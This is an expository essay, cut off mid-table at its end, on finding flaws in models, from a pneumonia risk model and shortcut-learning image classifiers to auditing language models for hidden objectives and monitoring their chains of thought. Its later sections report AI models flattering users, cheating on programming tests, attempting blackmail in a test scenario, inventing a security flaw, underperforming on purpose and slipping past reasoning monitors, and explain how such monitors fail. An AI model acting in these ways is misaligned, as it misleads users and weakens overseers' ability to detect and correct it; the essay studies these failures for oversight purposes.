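In the mid-1990s, a large research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that neural networks were the most accurate, as measured by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. The project still chose logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, even though it scored 0.77 on one dataset where the networks scored 0.86.

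The reason was a discovery made with another method, which learned readable rules. One rule assigned a lower risk of death to pneumonia patients with a history of asthma. This was true of the patients in the records, because hospitals usually sent people with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent home the kind of patients who had survived because of intensive care.

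Caruana and colleagues say the neural networks had certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers could have corrected it, for example by retraining the networks without asthma patients, but they did not know what else needed correcting. Pregnant women might also have received unusually intensive treatment, in which case a network might recommend sending them home too.

More testing on the same records would not have revealed the error. Asthma patients in the test set had also received intensive care, so the rule made the predictions more accurate. The model could also be said to have had the wrong objective, because the records showed who died after treatment, whereas the hospitals needed to know who would die without it. Lipton describes the error as a failure to carry over to a new situation, since using the model to make decisions would change the treatment that had made its predictions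 accurate.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, and trained a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Here p is the predicted probability of death and β₀ is a baseline. Each fⱼ is the contribution of one feature, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ is the joint contribution of two. These functions can take any shape, whereas linear models allow only straight lines. The pneumonia model has 46 terms for single features and 10 for pairs, and a designer can display each one as a graph or a coloured map.

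A baseline of −2.2 corresponds to a risk of about 10%. Suppose the asthma term is −0.5 and a patient's other terms add up to zero. The total is then −2.7, a risk of 6.3%. If a doctor changed the asthma term to +0.5, the total would be −1.7 and the risk 15.4%.

The asthma graph shows that the model treats asthma as protective. Because the model adds up its terms, the graph shows the whole effect of asthma, apart from any terms that pair it with another feature. In a neural network, the effect is spread over many weights and can vary with the patient's other features, so no single graph shows it. The additive model is also easy to repair, because a designer can delete or redraw one term and leave the others alone.

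Making the model readable did not make it less accurate. Its AUC on this dataset was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The neural networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02, so the model was roughly as accurate as they were.

The graphs also showed patterns that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more intensive care, but had not yet confirmed this. The graph for heart rate had an odd shape because the records contained no rates between 40 and 120. Hospital staff had apparently entered normal rates as zero.

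Caruana (2017) argued in a keynote talk that a human expert must be able to understand and edit a medical model before anyone uses it, however high its test score. The pneumonia case partly supports this. Experts found errors that had improved the model's test score, but they could recognise them only because they knew that asthma is dangerous. They might well have accepted a false pattern that sounded plausible. Large models are also impractical to read in full. Caruana and colleagues' second model, which predicted hospital readmission, had more than 4,000 terms, so they explained its predictions for three patients instead.

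### Shortcuts in text and images

Designers who use an opaque model have to rely on post-hoc explanations to find such errors. Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME, which approximates a model's behaviour near one input, could help people choose between two classifiers. Both classifiers sorted online posts by whether they were about atheism or Christianity. The posts contained accidental clues, such as authors' names and message headers. The researchers removed many of these clues from one classifier's training data, then tested both classifiers on websites about the same subjects, where guessing would be right half the time.

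| Training data | Accuracy on held-out posts | Accuracy on websites |
|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Posts with many accidental clues removed | 88.6% | 69.0% |

A designer who looked only at the usual test score would have chosen the worse classifier. People recruited online who were not machine learning experts were good at identifying the better one from explanations of a few predictions. In a further experiment, non-experts read explanations of the worse classifier and marked words for deletion. Three rounds, which took a person just under 11 minutes in total, made the classifier considerably more accurate on the websites.

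In their best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. All the wolves in its 20 training pictures stood in snow and none of the huskies did, so it learned to answer "wolf" whenever a picture had snow or a light background. The researchers showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, and asked whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. They then showed the students the same pictures with explanations that highlighted the parts that led to each prediction, and asked again.

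| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but no comparison group answered the questions twice without seeing explanations, so some students might have noticed the snow just by looking again. The flaw was also easy to see, and almost half the students had mentioned it before they saw any explanation.

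In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues found an accidental flaw in an image classifier trained on a widely used collection of 9,963 pictures. They used a method that works backwards through a model to divide its output among the pixels. When the classifier recognised a horse, the most important pixels were often in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the organisers and participants of the competition that used these pictures had overlooked the tags for years.

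Lapuschkin and colleagues checked the explanation by editing pictures. When they cut the tag out of horse pictures, the classifier's confidence dropped sharply. When they added a tag to a picture of a Ferrari, its output changed from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag had almost no effect on a neural network trained on the same task, although both models had scored well on horses.

Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts how Pfungst showed that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer. The horse had been responding to small changes in the questioner's posture.

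Checking heat maps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also wrote software that groups similar ones. For horses, it found four groups of pictures. The horse and rider mattered in one group, hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and the tag in the other two. The software also revealed that the neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that the designers had added to make the pictures square. Around aeroplanes, this padding was usually plain blue, like the sky. The researchers had missed this flaw when they looked through heat maps for all 20 types of object.

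Heat maps of a network that had learned to play a pinball video game showed that it ignored the flippers. It had learned to nudge the table so that the ball kept rolling over a high-scoring switch without triggering the game's penalty for tilting. Anyone watching it play could have seen the problem. The fault lay in the objective, because the network was maximising the score as its designers had asked.

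### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

A wrong objective is harder to notice when the software ranks patients. Many American health systems use such software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex health needs. By industry estimates, such tools assess about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the scores from one widely used algorithm with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

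Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the gap disappeared. This raised the share of Black patients in the group that qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

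The developers had trained the algorithm to predict the cost of each patient's care the following year, and it did this about equally well for Black and White patients. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, the average cost was $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this to unequal access to care and differences in how patients and doctors interact. Accurate cost predictions therefore understated how much help Black patients needed.

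Obermeyer and colleagues could find this disparity without knowing how the algorithm combined its inputs. An explanation of individual scores might have been reassuring, because diagnoses and past spending are sensible predictors of cost. But to explain the disparity, they had to know the algorithm's objective, which makers of commercial algorithms often keep private. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that outside researchers can usually document a disparity but only guess at its cause.

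Because the researchers also had the training data, they could test other objectives. They trained three models in the same way, each to predict a different outcome, and examined the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| What the model predicts | Share of all costs from these patients | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
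| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the objective almost doubled the share of Black patients, while the other results changed much less. The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A trial version that predicted a combination of health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

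Doctors made the final decision about many patients but did little to correct the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, and would have made up 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random.

### Equality of opportunity

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, propose another test of this kind. Let Y = 1 mean that a person would repay a loan, Ŷ = 1 that the model approves the loan, and A the group to which the person belongs. The model satisfies equality of opportunity if

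Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1).

People who would repay must have the same chance of approval in both groups. A lender that approves 80% of these applicants in one group and 60% in the other fails the test. A stricter condition, equalised odds, also requires equal approval rates among people who would not repay. Neither condition requires the groups to have the same overall approval rate, so a perfect predictor would pass even if one group repaid more often.

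Hardt and colleagues call such tests "oblivious" because they do not use the model's features or formula. An examiner needs only the predictions, the outcomes and each person's group, so they can test a model even if its designers keep its workings secret. Inspecting the list of inputs would not have revealed the disparity in the health-care algorithm, which did not use race.

Hardt and colleagues show that an oblivious test cannot distinguish between two situations that produce identical statistics, even if the features are related to the outcome in different ways and people might consider one situation fair and the other unfair. These tests also need outcome data, some of which may be missing. A lender, for example, never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

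The test also depends on which outcome the examiner chooses as Y. If Y meant high future cost, the test would compare the chances of Black and White patients with high future costs and leave out sick patients whose care cost little. An examiner who chooses the outcome the model was trained to predict can therefore repeat the designers' mistake.

### Flaws that nobody suspects

In the husky experiment, students looked at pictures that contained the snow, but a designer may not know which pictures to look at. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this problem by planting flaws in models that classified hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog breeds. They added a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a model as flawed only if adding the same signal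 to other images switched its answer to that class more than 85% of the time.

Heat maps usually highlighted a tag or stripes when the model relied on them, but were less reliable for the blur. They also gave false alarms, highlighting features the model ignored. For the dog pictures, the researchers scored how closely each map resembled an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. Four methods scored between 0.71 and 0.88 on models that relied on the tag, and between 0.73 and 0.81 on models that ignored it. A highlighted tag was therefore weak evidence that the model used it. No map could highlight the tag if the examiner had only pictures without it.

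Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend using a dog breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Some received a warning about possible false signals. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
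|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

None of the explanation methods led people to clearly reject the flawed model unless they were given a warning, and even then only the method that measures the importance of named concepts did. That method requires the examiner to name the suspected concept in advance. People who saw heat maps without a warning still rated the flawed model one point lower than the sound one, while those who saw no explanation rated both the same. A designer with only one model could not make this comparison and might still approve the model with a rating of 3.

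*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replied that some post-hoc explanations may be able to reveal unknown flaws. Its method measures whether explanations of flawed and sound models differ. Detection requires a measurable difference, but a person still has to notice it and work out what it means.

*Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) also planted a flaw, by adding coughs to recordings used to train a model that recognises emotions in speech. The explanations located the coughs well, with an AUC of 0.92. The paper concludes that they would expose the problem to a developer who did not know about it, but it did not test this with such developers. The explanations also gave the coughs some importance in a model trained on the original recordings. This may have been accurate, since an unfamiliar noise can affect a model that never learned to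 rely on it, but a developer could wrongly conclude that the model had learned to rely on coughs.

In one design for models that explain their own predictions, one part of the model selects the words that matter, and another part makes a prediction from those words alone. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) found that this selection can create a false correlation even when the original data contain none.

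More recent methods are meant to reduce the need for a person to suspect the right flaw in advance. *UNMASK* (2026) searches the training texts for attributes associated with a label, then tests whether the trained classifier depends on them, since many accidental patterns in the data may have no effect on the classifier. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) maps the concepts inside an image model and flags those that the model relies on but that rarely accompany the object in unbiased pictures, so it still requires a supply of such pictures.

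*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) looks for a false pattern in the changes that further training made to a model's weights, and it needs no labelled examples of the flaw. Its mathematical guarantee holds only under certain assumptions, and when they fail, someone who knows the subject must judge whether the pattern is false. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for separating a network's internal activity into simpler features, have shown promise when the false signal is simple but often fail on data unlike the training data. The paper still calls detecting false correlations a significant challenge.

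### When outcome data are enough

Examiners can tell from outcomes alone that a model has the wrong objective if they measure the outcome they want separately from the one the model predicts. Obermeyer and colleagues needed health records as well as bills to find that cost was the wrong objective. If they had studied only the model's internal workings, they would have found a reasonable way to predict cost.

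A model's results can also reveal that it relies on a shortcut, if the examiner has cases in which the shortcut fails. Testing on the websites revealed the weakness of Ribeiro and colleagues' classifier before anyone read an explanation. Adebayo and colleagues mention a model for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. Testing it on images from a hospital with different scanners might expose that fault. Explanations help examiners choose which cases to try, as the heat maps did with the source tag. The edited pictures then provided stronger evidence than the maps.

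Inspecting how a model works is hardest to replace with other checks when existing practice has shaped the outcomes in its data. The pneumonia records fit the asthma rule, and no hospital could ethically withhold care to test it. A designer could have tested even an opaque model by removing asthma from a patient's record and comparing the predictions, but only after thinking to check asthma. With 46 features, a designer can test each one in turn, but not every combination. For a photograph, nobody can list in advance every tag, border and background that might affect the prediction.

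## How developers examine what a language model is pursuing

A designer can graph the pneumonia model's asthma term because the model has 46 listed features and predicts a single outcome. A chatbot has no such list of features, and people use it to write programs, plan holidays and talk about a bereavement, so its developers can't judge from any single outcome whether it does what they intended.

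A language model's objective is also harder to identify. After the model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, a scoring system rates them, and the training makes highly rated responses more likely. The rating, or reward, often combines several signals, some from other models trained to imitate people's judgements. The finished model's objective depends on what it learned from these ratings, which may differ from what the developers meant to reward. A language model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

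### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

In late April 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the behaviour to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

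An invented example shows how this can happen. A user writes that she will quit her job tomorrow to become a poet. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user approval, and a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight w, the rewards are

candid: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w.

When w is 0.2, the candid reply scores higher than the flattering one, 0.72 to 0.66. Raising w to 0.3 puts the flattering reply ahead, 0.69 to 0.68, so training now favours flattery even though the primary signal still makes up 70% of the reward.

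The update generally did well in OpenAI's tests before release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But a trial that measures whether users like a model cannot show that it has learned to please them too much. OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery, although staff had discussed the risk. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days before the fuller account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

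Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that the company had released a model whose goals differed so clearly from the ones it wanted. OpenAI knew every signal in the reward, but knowing this formal objective did not enable its staff to predict what the model would learn from it.

The testers noticed the problem by talking to the model, without looking inside it. A test for flattery would probably have caught it too. OpenAI has since added one and promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the measurements look good. Developers also study a model's internal activity and written reasoning to find faults they have not thought to test for.

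### How researchers find concepts in a network's activity

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every word or part of a word. A single number in the list rarely has a clear meaning, because language models represent many concepts as overlapping combinations of the same numbers.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate these combinations. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes the procedure. Researchers run the language model on a large collection of texts and record its activations. They then train the autoencoder to convert each activation h into a much longer list z, in which only a few entries are active, and to rebuild the activation from that list. In a common version, the training minimises

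‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|.

Here ĥ is the rebuilt activation. The first term penalises differences between ĥ and the original activation, and the second penalises using many entries or large ones. λ sets the balance between the two.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, (3, 4), and the autoencoder can use three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could rebuild the activation from 3 units of the first direction and 4 of the second, 7 units in total, or from 5 units of the third alone. The penalty favours using only the third direction, which is more likely to correspond to one concept.

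Each entry of z is a feature. To interpret a feature, researchers collect the texts that activate it most strongly and look for what those texts have in common. If all the texts are about regulation, the researchers might label the feature "regulation". They can check the label by strengthening or weakening the feature and seeing how the model's output changes. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes an ambitious dream of listing all of a model's features to guarantee that it will not do dangerous things, such as deceive people. Current autoencoders rebuild activations only approximately, so their lists of features can be incomplete.

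In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, presented a different method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their "Jacobian lens" looks for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it ever does. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activation would affect the model's later activity, from which it chooses its words, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts. The average is a table of numbers, J, and the lens computes

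lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h)).

W is the model's own final step for turning activity into a score for every word in its vocabulary, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The result ranks the words that the activation makes the model more likely to output, now or later.

For example, the researchers gave a Claude model a message from a user who had taken Tylenol and said the pain was gone. Partway through the message, before the model had begun to reply, the top words included "safe" when the dose was 1,000 mg, and "unsafe" and "dangerous" when it was 8,000 mg, a dangerous overdose.

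Gurnee and colleagues call the lens imperfect. It covers only concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly unreadable. A well-practised behaviour might also bypass the activity the lens measures. In Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside author compared the lens with similar tools and set out to reproduce a small example on an openly available model.

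### Searching for an objective that researchers planted

To test whether such tools reveal what a model is pursuing, researchers need a model whose objective they already know. For the 2025 paper *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to believe that the scoring systems used in its training had certain biases, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. The model learned to satisfy these biases and hide that it was doing so.

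Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three of them found it. This result does not show how much the internal tools helped, because investigators can also learn a great deal by questioning a model.

Gurnee and colleagues later applied their lens to the same model. The words "reward" and "bias" were among the lens's top 25 entries at the start of the model's responses, even to "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the planted objective. The words also did not appear when the researchers used an older technique, the logit lens, on the model with the objective. However, the researchers knew to look for these two words. An investigator who did not would have seen them among more ordinary entries such as "assistant" and "chat".

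They also tested a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. When it began to answer harmless programming requests, words such as "fake" and "secretly" were prominent in the lens's output. These words had already appeared after the model was trained on documents about cheating, before reinforcement learning had rewarded it for cheating. The lens may therefore have detected an association with the topic rather than an intention to cheat.

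Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested how useful different tools were on a larger scale. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An automated investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its behaviour. The researchers counted an investigation as successful if any guess was right.

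With conversation alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another language model write a wide variety of prompts for the model under investigation, without looking inside it. Tools that used the model's internal activity did worse. The table shows their average effect on the success rate, compared with conversation alone.

| How the model acquired the behaviour | Milder training against confession | Stronger training against confession |
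|---|---|---|
| From documents describing it | +6.7 percentage points | −3.5 percentage points |
| From example conversations | +0.9 percentage points | −3.8 percentage points |

Internal tools sometimes gave the investigator a useful lead. One model was sceptical of AI regulation only when it discussed specific laws. The investigator identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts by talking to the model and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which pointed to features about regulation. But two of the tools that only varied the prompts succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts.

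In other cases the investigator had the evidence but misread it. One model wrote programs that passed tests by storing the expected answers. The autoencoder found features related to the format of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Some tools also produced false leads that distracted the investigator from questions that would have worked.

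These results are the best evidence for the objection that behavioural tests would find the same faults without examining the model's internals. They also fit the finding by Karvonen and colleagues that tools for examining internals did not help to predict ordinary behaviour. The comparison is limited, though, because all the behaviours were planted and a more capable investigator might make better use of the internal evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a 2025 exercise by Taylor and colleagues in which questioning alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed in tests.

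### When a model recognises a test

Behavioural tests are least informative when a model behaves well because it has noticed the test. Gurnee and colleagues found an example in a scenario where Claude Sonnet 4.5 manages a company's email and reads that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. In 180 runs, the model never tried to blackmail him.

As the model read the emails, the lens showed words such as "leverage", but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers then suppressed the activity associated with these signs that the scenario was artificial. The model wrote that it was in a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs.

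Someone who looked only at the model's actions would have seen nothing wrong. The lens gave a warning, but so did the model's written reasoning, which openly identified the scenario as a test in most of the original attempts. The experiment mainly showed what could happen when the model did not recognize the test. Even then, the model usually refused on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. The 7% figure comes from a model with part of its activity suppressed, so it is not an estimate of how often the ordinary model would blackmail somebody.

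Internal evidence can also help developers tell a mistake from a deliberate act. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic examined a session in which the model had failed to find a security flaw in a program and decided to invent one. The lens showed "panic" as the model changed its approach and "fake" before it wrote anything that suggested deception. An engineer who checked the report would have found that the flaw did not exist, but might have thought the model had made an honest mistake. Honest mistakes and deliberate fabrication may call for different changes to the training.

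Extensive checks can miss important behaviour. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour testing period before its staff could use Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, for tasks in which it acts with software tools. According to *Section 4a*, hugobowne's summary of the company's published safety report, specialists in alignment, security and model internals ran about 12 assessments in parallel. They found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, but they missed the most concerning behaviours, which emerged only when employees used the model under monitoring. Specialists in model internals took part, so their tools did not prevent this failure. A day of tests probably covers far fewer situations than weeks of ordinary work.

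Developers must also draw an overall conclusion from this evidence. In his commentary *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment in a later Anthropic model is low. But he complains that such ratings ultimately rest on impressions, because it is unclear what result would change them.

### What developers learn from written reasoning

Developers can read a model's written chain of thought without access to its activations. They can also have another language model, called a monitor, read this text and flag signs of misbehaviour. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that across 13 evaluations in 24 test environments, monitoring the reasoning was far more effective than monitoring only the model's output.

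*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as whether a monitor can use a model's reasoning to tell if the model is taking dangerous actions. This differs from faithfulness, which hint tests measure, because reasoning can omit much of what produced an answer and still reveal a plan to cheat.

In July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Its subtitle calls monitorability a "new and fragile opportunity". It is fragile partly because developers may be tempted to train a model not to write down bad intentions.

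Suppose an honest attempt at a hard programming task earns an average reward of 0.3. Cheating earns 1, but the developers subtract 1 if a monitor finds signs of cheating in the model's reasoning, so only undetected cheating is rewarded. The penalty discourages detectable cheating, but cheating that leaves no sign in the reasoning still earns the most. If the monitor then raised fewer warnings, the developers could not tell whether the model was cheating less or only revealing less. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, cite several earlier studies in which training against a monitor made reasoning less informative.

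Their own experiments show that a faulty reward can cause trouble even if nobody trains on the reasoning. They gave three models three kinds of task and rewarded them for something other than what the instructions said. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but only responses that exceeded it earned the reward. In another, the model scored two answers that people liked equally and earned more for preferring the one by Google's Gemini. The third rewarded programs that passed some of their tests but not all.

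Models trained on a faulty reward did what that reward favoured in 87% of cases on average, compared with 5% for models trained on the correct reward. A monitor that read the models' reasoning flagged only 18% of the violations. Some responses were three times the word limit, although the reasoning was mainly about staying within it.

Yan and Hewitt also tested whether the monitor could identify which reward had shaped a model. They multiplied the share of violations it flagged by the share of other responses it left unflagged. A perfect monitor would score 1, and one that flagged half of all responses at random would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The monitor averaged 0.17, mostly because it missed violations.

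To remedy this, the researchers had a language model compare responses that had received different rewards and describe what the reward seemed to favour. They then added this description to the training prompts. The models began to mention the faulty reward in their reasoning, and monitorability rose by 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. A developer might gain as much by reading the description. A developer who learns from it that the reward favours Gemini regardless of content can correct the reward instead of training a model on it.

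Writing too many words takes no planning, so these results are compatible with the idea that models reveal more when a task forces them to reason in writing. But needing written reasoning doesn't guarantee that monitoring it will work. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) distinguished four degrees to which an answer can depend on written reasoning and found monitoring failures at all three they tested.

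### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers instructed it to avoid detection, it could underperform in evaluations without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes got past them in sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that the model was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text.

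OpenAI stressed that its findings about evasion came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade. But *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes a passage from the system card, OpenAI's detailed safety report on the model, which says that the decline also appeared in the company's standard evaluations.

Astra's behaviour seemed to improve. OpenAI tested whether models would exceed their authorised scope when given a difficult or impossible task. Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks from inside the company, Astra also received about half as many warnings as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. The drop in warnings is harder to interpret because, if the monitor relied partly on the written reasoning, a model that revealed less would receive fewer warnings even if it behaved the same. The scope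 test avoids this problem to the extent that it measures actions, but a model that recognised the test might have behaved better than usual.

Some of the concern was about Astra's "looped" network, which can pass its activity through the same layers repeatedly and so do more work without writing anything down. Experts told Fortune (2026) they feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. Their concern was not that the design necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard.

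The trend continued in November 2026. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says that the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests and showed more signs of recognising evaluations. Its results on most alignment tests were similar to GPT-6 Astra's, but they are weaker evidence of good behaviour if it more often recognised that it was being tested.

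That month, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also described how the company tries to avoid depending on any single check. The company says it measures monitorability during training and again before release. It relies most on isolation and monitoring during training, when a model's alignment is least certain, and more on alignment and system-level controls once people are using the model. OpenAI had also held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

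Outsiders still depend largely on what developers choose to report. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers regularly publish an indicator for each of five conditions that monitoring requires. The conditions form a chain, so the earliest one to fail would show where monitoring first broke down. The proposal specifies what to disclose but lets developers choose how to measure it. Developers could therefore adopt better methods, but outsiders might then struggle to tell whether an indicator changed because of the model or the new method.

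## Filter bubbles: an unintended effect and what disclosure shows about it

The filter bubble is the usual example of unintended harm that a recommender system might do. Eli Pariser, an internet activist, set out the idea in *The Filter Bubble* (2011). When he asked two friends to search Google for "BP" during the company's 2010 oil spill, one saw news about the spill and the other saw investment information. He had also noticed that his conservative friends were disappearing from his Facebook feed, apparently because he clicked more often on his liberal friends' links. He argues that each person is alone in their bubble, did not choose to enter it and cannot see what it leaves out.

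Bozdag (2013), in *Bias in algorithmic filtering and personalization*, contrasts Pariser's filter bubble with an older fear of the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, that people would deliberately filter out opinions they disliked. In a filter bubble, the software does the filtering for them by predicting what they want. Pariser thinks that people have an aspirational self, which wants variety, and a current self, which wants something easy, and that the software caters only to the current one.

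Bozdag's own aim was to show where bias can enter a filtering system. The table gives an example for each stage.

| Stage | Example of how bias enters |
|---|---|
| Collecting sources | Search engines do not index every web page. |
| Selecting and ranking | Facebook reportedly gave a comment four times the weight of a "like". |
| Decisions by staff | Google manually demoted some websites. |
| Personalisation | Facebook could hide posts by friends with whom a user had not interacted for some time. |
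| Reactions of other users | On Reddit, a story's first 10 votes counted as much as the next 100. |

Pariser's claim is mainly about personalisation, but any of these stages may cause a user to miss a post. Personalisation can also reduce other biases. Bozdag cites Eric Goldman's argument that it weakens the advantage of popular websites because not everyone gets the same results.

It is also hard to find out what users want. A click on a post suggests some interest, but users who don't click may not have noticed it. Asking them is unreliable too. In a study that Bozdag describes, some people who said they were not interested in politics meant only local politics, and later showed interest in international news.

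### How clicks can narrow a feed

Pariser's Facebook example implies a feedback loop, in which the software shows more of what a user clicks on, and she then clicks on it more because she sees more of it. Suppose a feed starts with equal numbers of posts about two topics, football and politics. The user clicks on 60% of the football posts and 50% of the political ones. In each round, the software sets the topics' shares in proportion to their clicks in the round before. If football has share s in one round, its share in the next is

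s′ = 0.6s / (0.6s + 0.5(1 − s)).

Each round multiplies the ratio of football to politics by 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2. After ten rounds the ratio is 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, and football fills 86% of the feed. The user likes the two topics almost equally, but the software exaggerates the difference because it counts clicks without adjusting for how many posts of each kind it showed her.

The result depends heavily on these assumptions. The table compares the basic version with three others.

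| Version | Football after 1 round | After 10 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares follow clicks | 54.5% | 86.1% | Almost 100% |
| Shares follow clicks, but the software always splits a fifth of the feed equally between the topics | 53.6% | 64.9% | 65.9% |
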